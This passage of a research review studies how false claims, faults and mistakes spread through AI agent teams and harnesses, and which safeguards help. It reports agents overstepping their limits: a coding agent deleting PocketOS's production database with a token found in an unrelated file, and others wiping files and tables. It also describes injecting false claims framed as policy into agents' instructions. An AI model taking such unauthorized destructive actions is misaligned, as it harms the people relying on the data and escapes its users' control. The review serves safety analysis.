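Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if it states the claim or relies on it. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted it by round *t*. In the next round,

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)) [1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *βs*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*))]

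Here *β* is the chance that one message carrying the claim leads the agent reading it to adopt the claim, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. In a group of five agents that all read one another, the best fit was *β* = 0.37. An agent that receives the claim from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round, but an agent that receives it from all four has an 84% chance. The model treats the four messages as independent, even if all four agents got the claim from the same source.

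For the early phase, the researchers derive a simple rule. The claim should spread if

*βρ* > *δ*

where *ρ*, the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, measures how strongly messages can feed back through the group. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a coordinator with four workers.

A claim can spread through a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, even though *ρ* is 0 and the rule predicts no growth. In a five-agent chain, the claim reached 92% of the agents without feedback, because each agent passed it on once. A low *ρ* therefore doesn't show that a design is safe, and Xie and colleagues themselves call the rule a heuristic.

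The model fitted these small tests closely, but the "claim" in them was a meaningless code word, so the tests measured copying more than belief. On logs of realistic attacks, the fit was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Further experiments used six common frameworks for building agent teams. How far a false claim got depended heavily on how it entered.

| How the claim entered | Result |
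|---|---|
| In the standing instructions of the entry agent | Every agent adopted it in five frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth |
| In a worker's instructions, in two teams with a coordinator | 10% and 16% of agents adopted it |
| As a plain message | It rarely reached the final product, except on math tasks in one framework (47%) |
| As a message framed as company policy or similar | It reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and 32% to 52% in the sixth |

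The result for the entry agent has attracted the most attention, but it overstates the risk from ordinary mistakes because models learn to trust their standing instructions, and accidental errors seldom start there. An ordinary mistake is more like a plain message, which most teams resisted. The policy framing still matters for accidents because a careless memory summary can make an unendorsed claim look like the user's own rule. In several teams that included a reviewer, every agent adopted the claim.

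The researchers also put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and checks each one against a record of confirmed claims. The filter passes claims that the record supports and returns those it contradicts to the sender, with the evidence against them. If the sender fails to fix a returned claim after several attempts, the filter removes it. The main choice is how to treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

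| Treatment of messages | Final products without the false claim | Usable products without it | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Filter labels uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Filter verifies uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Filter verifies every uncertain claim | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
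| A different guard replaces whole messages it judges unsafe | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

The guard in the last row stopped many false claims but usually stopped the work too, so a low rate of false claims isn't enough. Some results were also worse than the averages. With one framework and the policy framing, the least resource-intensive version of the filter kept only 58% of products free of the false claim. Verification relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many real tasks have no such reference.

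When the filter detected false claims but didn't block or return them, only 3% of final products were free of the claim, compared with 2% without any protection. Similarly, in the database experiment described earlier, a warning helped little, while withholding the suspect count helped much more.

### When later agents correct the error

Errors do not inevitably spread between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1 by how poorly the evidence supported it.

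In three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last (lower is better). From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed false, and 7% got worse. Some of the improvement came with a loss of content, as agents deleted 11% of the claims. They also introduced errors into another 4% that had been right, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

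Part of the improvement may come from switching to a model that scores better on this measure. GPT-5.3's overall score matches the average for the first position exactly, and Llama 3's matches the score for the third, so each model apparently always held the same position in the main runs. A comparison of different orders supports this explanation, with final scores ranging from 0.26 with Llama 3 last to 0.34 with GPT-5.3 last. But even 0.34 is better than a single agent's 0.42, so rewriting by other models probably helped too.

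These results are consistent with those of Xie and colleagues if the outcome depends on whether the next agent has its own access to the truth. Photosynthesis appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can recognize a false statement about it. The training data doesn't cover which supplier sent `invoice_03.pdf` or where a company moved its data last week. Agents usually pass one another information of this second kind, which they can check only by looking at the source.

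### Messages that arrive incomplete

A claim can also become misleading as it passes between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents working on 100 web, programming and office tasks. Of 15,882 runs with such a fault, 80% failed. In about a fifth of the failures with complete records, there was no sign of a problem when the fault occurred.

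Truncated messages were the most misleading. When a message was readable but lacked required evidence, 76% of the resulting failures were silent. When the whole message was lost at the same point, no failures were silent, because the loss was visible. The scoring was strict, however. One run counted as a silent failure despite a correct final answer, because the checking agent had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

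Success depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In runs with a fault, teams with a single path from the worker to the deciding agent succeeded about 3% of the time, while teams with a second, direct path succeeded 53% of the time. In a matched comparison, switching to the two-path design made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%.

The direct path carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the fault, so it was bound to help when only the other path was damaged. When the fault came before the two paths split, the advantage was less than one percentage point, so the result doesn't show that more paths always help.

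Resending messages fixed lost messages, and suppressing duplicates fixed repeated ones. For damaged evidence, Zhou and colleagues had the harness check that everything required was present and reread the source if anything was missing. On one set of tasks, this raised the success rate with truncated evidence from 44% to 78%, the same rate as without a fault. Forwarding another copy of the damaged evidence didn't help. When the fault also affected every path for rereading the source, none of the 18 test runs recovered.

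### Common labels for failures in agent teams

Researchers often classify such failures with labels from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that study drew on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks and sorted failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of the labels and applies the scheme to its own runs.

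| Group | Examples of labels |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task or role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, approving a wrong result |

The labels describe what is visible in a log, and one label can cover several causes. A reviewer may approve a wrong result because it read the same false note as the agent that produced it, or because it treated the problem as another agent's job. The labels also come from teams that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some labels, such as a lost conversation history, assume a shared process and don't apply to agents that each keep a private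 context.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't remove these failures, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. A later experiment gives this some support.

### Problems that no agent takes on

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both requirements, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

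The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps, however. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The researchers attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Each programmer agent mostly kept to its own part. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix this when they did. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, which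 wasn't a significant share. The researchers observed these behaviors without controlling them, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

Several changes to the team helped. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an unmodified team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Document stating the safety requirements | 15.2 | 5.3 |
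| One agent leads on safety and may edit any file | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The safety lead, by contrast, was a single agent with both the duty to test the whole program and permission to change anyone's part of it. Because the two goals conflict, these gains also made the programs more expensive to use or less popular with readers. All the models came from Anthropic, so other models may behave differently.

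### Does a second agent make the work safer?

When agents check each other's work, one may notice an error that another missed. *The Six Sigma Agent* builds on this idea and proposes using redundancy and consensus to improve reliability. If each checker independently misses 20% of errors, three checkers together miss 0.8%.

But checkers that use the same model or read the same notes are not independent. Let *c* be the share of errors that all of them miss for a common reason, and *m* the chance that one checker misses any other error. Then *k* checkers together miss a share

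*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *c* at 10% and *m* at 11%, one checker still misses about 20% of errors, and three miss about 10%. A hundred would also miss about 10%, because adding checkers doesn't reduce the errors that all of them miss.

Discussion between agents can create shared errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed group discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Most failures came from poor correction or poor group decisions, and many appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. The sample includes only failed discussions, so it can't be used to estimate how often discussion helps. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from other agents suppressed one agent's correct minority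 view.

A harness can keep agents more independent by having each one record its answer before it sees the others'. It can also give a checking agent the original evidence instead of another agent's summary. In the Downloads folder example, a second agent that reads "`invoice_03 (1).pdf` is a duplicate" and approves the deletion adds almost no protection. If it had to open both PDFs before seeing that note, it could discover that the invoices came from different suppliers and, if the harness allowed it, block the deletion.

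## When one agent's mistake reaches production systems

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds, and no second agent or person had to approve it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

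### From a staging task to a deleted database

The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. According to Crane, the agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway.

The agent needed an API token for this, a string that a program sends in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed every other operation. The agent sent Railway the `volumeDelete` command with the ID of a volume, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

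Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why an agent working on staging used the ID of a production volume. The two environments may have shared the volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong ID.

| Link in the chain | What would have stopped the chain there |
|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch | Reporting the mismatch and waiting for the user |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A workspace that contains only the credentials the task needs |
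| The token allows every operation | A token that can change domains and nothing else |
| The volume belongs to production | Separate accounts for staging and production, or a check of what uses the volume |
| Railway deletes it immediately | Approval by a person, or a delay before the data is gone |
| The backups go with the volume | A recent copy stored elsewhere, under different credentials |

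Reporting the mismatch depends on the model's judgment. PocketOS or Railway could have put the other measures in place for any model.

Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental businesses to find that their bookings had disappeared, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the old copy also meant that businesses that had joined in the past three months were missing from the database, while the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

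Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, had wrongly described the missing months as permanently lost. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab doesn't say in the post which copy Railway used.

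### Who was responsible?

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, and argues that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made that scope the easiest choice.

However, a narrower token might not have been enough. Workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, but Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, a token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

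Other critics blamed PocketOS. Computing reports that many users on X saw user error as an equal cause, and Jacobs faults the company for letting the agent work with production-level access. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. The criticism is still partly fair, because leaving a token in a file that an agent can read gives the agent that token, even if nobody intends it. Railway's customers were also divided in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum. One reply pointed to the token left in "a random file", while others wanted tokens with narrower scope.

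The immediate deletion was documented behavior. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In that customer's thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

The agent's own part is harder to judge because Crane's post doesn't include the log from before the deletion. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and Landymore, a journalist at Futurism, notes that Crane's account relies heavily on it. Like the Replit and Gemini agents' statements, this explanation can't establish the cause without the log.

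Some of the confession can be checked against other evidence. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. The quoted rule on destructive commands refers to Git commands, so it doesn't literally cover deleting a Railway volume, although its purpose does.

If the agent really believed that the volume belonged only to staging, correcting that belief would probably have saved the production database. But even if the belief had been true, the agent would still have used a token meant for another purpose to delete a disk that nobody had asked it to delete. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the deletion fell outside *A*, the set of authorized actions, whatever the volume contained. Unlike the Gemini CLI run, this case therefore can't be fully explained by a false belief.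 The model exceeded its authority, though nothing in either account suggests that it intended to harm PocketOS.

The token's permissions determined how much damage this could do. If the token had covered only domains, the same attempt would have failed with an error, unless the agent had then found a stronger token. That is a realistic possibility, since it had already searched for one.

Crane complains that two safeguards, Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules, failed at once. Both were text that the same model had to read and follow, so they were not independent. Crane and Abdelwahab largely agree here. Crane wants enforcement in the token system and the API, and Abdelwahab wants reversible deletions and tokens whose permissions match the task.

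A content filter would not have helped, as in the earlier incidents, but a permission check that blocked the word `volumeDelete` would have. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the command like any request from an automated deployment script.

### Similar cases from July to October 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 emptied a personal website's database in July. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. For this command, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it clears and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma cleared that one.

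All 22 tables were reset, and two disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them. The command's name, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison, so a rule against delete commands would have missed it. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. This account is based on the developer's own Reddit post.

The September case also comes from one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), explains that the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the working files. While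 clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to.

Of the roughly 55,500 files deleted, only about 7,300 were supposed to be. The deletion also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could not restore the files, though it could still list thousands of file names. Version history kept on the same disk therefore gave little protection.

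In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company gave it access to a server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays this claim along with a denial from TV4, the channel that was to air the show. TV4's program director blamed the "human factor", "not AI", and said the main problem was a backup that didn't work. Both sides agree that the edit is gone, and TV4 says the raw footage survives. The agent's role remains unproven, so the case is better evidence of a backup failure than of an agent's mistake.

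In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) compiled a larger collection, selecting 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed organizations without an outside attacker from 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026. They count 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services, 23 of silently corrupted data and 19 of financial loss. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December.

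Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security products and benefits if companies see agents as dangerous. They sorted the records with Claude and then reviewed them by hand. Their three main categories add up to 218 incidents instead of 188, and they don't explain why. The examples include robotaxi failures and one user's personal computer, which fit the label "enterprise" only loosely. They also describe part of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, though Railway had recovered it a month earlier. The collection shows that such incidents recur across many products, but it can't show how often agents cause them, because nobody counted the runs that went well. Wider use and more press attention could also explain much of the rise.

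### Steps that change the environment

Controlled tests show that an agent can refuse harmful requests and still damage a project. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated project folders. Some folders contained malicious instructions. Others offered a risky shortcut or contained a warning showing that an ordinary request was dangerous. For example, resetting a database is routine in development but catastrophic in production. Even the best model committed harmful violations in more than 54% of tasks.

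Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, had looked very safe on refusal tests. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of cases on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in none on AgentHarm, a version for agents. Because Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard, the 54% rate doesn't predict the rate in everyday work.

A separate project with the same name asks which steps matter most. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, divide actions into *mutating* ones, which change the environment, and *non-mutating* ones, which only gather information. Canceling a booking is mutating, and looking it up is not. They studied runs on τ-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and counted how many more or fewer actions of each type an agent took than a successful reference run. They then fitted a model of the form

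ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>mut</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>non</sub>

where *p* is the chance of success and the two *d* terms are the differences in the number of mutating and non-mutating actions. The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) gives the odds of success.

Each extra or missing mutating action reduced the odds of success by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks, depending on the model. For non-mutating actions, the reduction was 1% to 19%. If an agent has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks imply that one extra or missing mutating action lowers that chance to about 14%, while a non-mutating one lowers it to about 76%.

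Part of this contrast comes from how τ-Bench scores runs. It compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra cancellation usually causes a failure by definition, while an extra lookup can't change the database. The measure also compares only the number of actions, so a run with the right number of wrong changes shows no deviation. The result still helps in deciding where to put checks. Mutating actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so a harness can check all of them while interrupting about one step in six.

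Cuadron and colleagues built such a check. Before each action that would change data, a second model describes the action to the user in plain language and asks for confirmation. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and keeps only the most relevant parts of a long history in context. The table shows success rates without and with these safeguards. "Verified" marks a version of the test in which the researchers corrected faulty tasks.

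| Test | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline Verified | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail Verified | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 42.6% → 45.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

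On the corrected tasks, the weakest model gained the most. Gains for the other models were mostly small, with two slight declines. SWE-Bench Verified had no user to ask, so only the reminders could help there.

The researchers also tested reminders and confirmation separately with Qwen3-Thinking. On Airline Verified, each alone raised success from 58% to 68–69%, and both together raised it to 78.7%. On Retail Verified, each alone reached almost 81%, but the combination reached only 77.7%. More safeguards may not always be better, although random variation or a ceiling on this test could also explain the difference.

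Another language model played the user in these experiments. It answered every question and had a definite goal, whereas a busy person may approve a request without reading it. The safeguard also relies on a model to recognize which actions are mutating and to describe them accurately. In the PocketOS case, the model might have described the action as "delete the staging volume to fix the credentials", and a developer could reasonably have agreed.

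### Limiting what a wrong step can do

A narrow credential limits the damage without relying on anyone's description. Crane proposes that companies restrict tokens by operation, environment and resource. An agent with a token for changing one service's domains could then at worst misconfigure those domains.

Tokens should also expire soon and stay out of files that an agent can search. In Railway's newer connection for outside agents, the user logs in through a browser and selects which projects the agent may access. The agent gets a short-lived token, and no token stays on the disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Railway also says that its own built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*,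 a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports losing a database and its disk after asking that agent to analyze a connection error. This is one party's report, and the thread contains no reply from Railway's staff.

A separate test environment protects production only if nothing in it links to production. In the September case, the test copy looked separate, but 614 of its folders pointed to live files. A stricter design gives staging its own account, credentials and storage, so attempts to reach production from there fail. Developers can test this by trying to open a production record with the credentials available in staging.

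With *delayed deletion*, also called soft deletion, the provider marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while so that someone can restore it. Railway introduced this for volume deletions through its API soon after the PocketOS incident (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay is 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and according to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. This would very likely have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes.

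A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office. Delayed deletion of volumes also would not have helped in the Prisma case, because that command emptied the tables and left the disk in place. Recovering the emptied tables requires an earlier copy of the data.

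The delay can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw that a deleted volume still appeared in the list, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. Repeating the same deletion does no harm, but an agent with the same false belief might try a more drastic method. In another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot says that nobody, including staff, can shorten the delay, so an agent can't persuade anyone to make a deletion final early.

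As with the email deletions, approval has to come from a person, because an agent can easily type a volume's name or add an option that skips the confirmation prompt. Railway's documentation describes a stricter rule for one command, which deletes files on a volume and has to be run by a person rather than an AI agent. But a check in Railway's command-line program would not have affected the PocketOS agent, which sent its request straight to the API.

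The API itself therefore has to hold the request until a person approves it. The provider should write the approval question from its own records, stating, for example, that the volume serves the production database and that customers are using it now. This could correct the agent's false belief as well as the user's. The approval also has to go through a channel the agent can't use, so a link sent by email gives no protection if the agent can read the inbox.

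## What harness controls achieve, and the failures a harness adds

A narrower token would probably have protected PocketOS's database, but it wouldn't help when an agent acts on a fact it has invented. Wang and colleagues used their 95 failed runs to compare which errors different controls could address. For each run, the annotating model listed every type of control that could have observed the error and reached the damaged state. It also named the most direct one.

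### Which controls could have reached the error

| Control | What it does | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the agent didn't use | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and tests of success at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs | Looks at the environment again before the agent acts | 43% | 17 runs |
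| Stopping rule | Ends or interrupts a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Stored sources | Records where each fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Has a person inspect the work | 33% | None |
| Tests | Check the result automatically | 21% | 8 runs |

The shares overlap because several controls could have caught the same error. Storing a source with each claim was most often the most direct control, mainly in runs where an agent had made something up. A rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected the made-up claim.

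These are judgments about logs. Nobody added the controls and reran the agents, so 74% isn't a measured success rate. The figure for the judge is especially optimistic because it nearly equals the 72% of runs that contained evidence against the error. To achieve it, a judge would have to act on such evidence, which the agents in those runs rarely did, even when their job was to verify.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 runs. In another 56, the agent would have repeated the error after the restore because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. Recovering the 35 runs would also have required knowing where the error began, which is hard to establish even with the complete log.

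Reports from real use also show that recovery features often fall short. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) graded 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature in 38 harnesses and similar systems. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in one of 15. A user of the programming agent Aider typed `/undo` to reverse a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work too. In Kilo Code, another programming agent, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left its subagents' edits in place.

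Logs had the best record, with a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let the user find and repair the problem. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub complaints, which people file when something breaks, so these counts aren't failure rates. The reports do show how an undo feature can work as designed and still lose someone's work. Hapuarachchi also found no harness that could compensate for an agent's external effects, although several research prototypes can.

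### Experiments that changed the harness

Shah and Kathrotia traced 120 deliberate faults, including constraints lost in compaction, reused approvals and incomplete restores. Their experiment also included 120 harmless runs, so it shows how often their records of state transfers raise false alarms. They compared their harness with two simpler forms of logging.

| What the harness records | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
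|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, with checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model-based checks as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Standard traces produced many false alarms because they don't store approvals, so the checker couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. Most of the improvement came from simple comparisons, such as checking whether an identifier was still present after compaction. These comparisons missed only constraints that were lost when a summary paraphrased them.

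The simple checks add little overhead. They took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer and 82 microseconds for compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. Checking a paraphrased constraint requires an extra model call, and Shah and Kathrotia didn't measure the overhead of that call.

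Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber real ones when harmful runs are rare. The experiment also measured only whether the harness detected a fault, which doesn't ensure that the agent will finish the task correctly.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a control affects the task itself. The agent used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do household tasks in a text simulation. A quarter of the way through, the harness replaced the latest observation with one from two actions earlier. The researchers then continued each run twice from the same point. In one continuation the harness did nothing, and in the other it did a *refresh*, meaning it observed the environment again and showed the agent the result.

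This design separates two effects that an average hides. A refresh can *rescue* a run that would otherwise fail, or *harm* one that would otherwise succeed, and

change in success rate = rescue rate − harm rate

In 106 tasks with an outdated observation, refreshing it immediately rescued 17 runs and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the observation was still correct, refreshing it rescued 2 runs and harmed 6, a net loss of 3.8 points. These estimates imply that refreshing every run would help only if more than about 36% of runs had an outdated observation. Both estimates are rough because their confidence intervals include zero.

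Xiao and colleagues therefore trained three simple statistical models to determine when to refresh. One estimates whether the agent has received a faulty observation, and the other two estimate its chance of success with and without a refresh. On 75 new tasks, each run with a correct observation and with three kinds of faulty observation, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. The harness turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, and it never refreshed when the observation was correct. A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever the run looked abnormal, raised the success rate by 2.0 percentage points, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

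Three quarters of these test runs contained a fault. If only one run in twenty did, the same results would imply a gain of about 0.2 points.

Asking the agent to replan without looking again did worse than a refresh. Replanning lost 15 points when the observation was correct and gained only 1.5 when it was outdated, while a refresh at the same moment gained 13.4. But refreshing without showing the agent the result still gained about 10 points, so much of the benefit came from something other than the new information. The extra action may have broken a pattern the agent was repeating.

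Larger changes to a harness can produce larger gains. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave Claude Code, running the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, an explicit record of the task's state, limits on how much context each stage carries, and an independent auditor. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, but the comparison doesn't show which addition was responsible.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a harness one at a time. With a model of 9 billion parameters, removing the task ledger and the controls that depend on it lowered the score on unseen tasks by 0.145, and removing a file of lessons from earlier work lowered it by 0.076. On the tasks used for development, removing the mid-run checkpoint, the final check or a set of hard blocks made no measurable difference. But this is weak evidence against hard blocks, because a score for finished work can miss the violations they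 prevent. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the share of unseen tasks on which the agent delivered anything fell from 88% to 73% without the final check.

### When the harness causes the failure

The harness is also software and has its own faults. A content filter ended 26 Magentic-One runs, and in 25 of them the harness supplied the final answer. The benchmark's human annotators blamed the coordinating agent in four of these 25 runs and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21. A developer who relied on those labels would probably try to fix the wrong component.

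While using ToolMaze, a set of tests for agents with tools, Dip and colleagues found a subtler fault in which the harness corrupted the agent's state without any mistake by the model. Models sometimes requested several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first call but stored the whole reply, so the model later read its own requests and treated calls that had never run as completed. The researchers fixed this by storing each reply only up to its first call, and repeated every affected run.

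A harness can also remove evidence before the model sees it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied their own agent, which searches records of a computer's activity for the causes of faults. In 720 runs, the harness cut off 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, and every cut left the data in a broken format. The model's context window had room for more, since the largest prompt filled less than 6% of it.

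The cut removed whatever came last. In the shortened results, the list of programs that started during the recording reached the model 99.3% of the time, while the list of programs that were already running reached it only 4.7% of the time. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults involving the first group of programs, depending on the application, and 0 to 24 of 60 involving the second.

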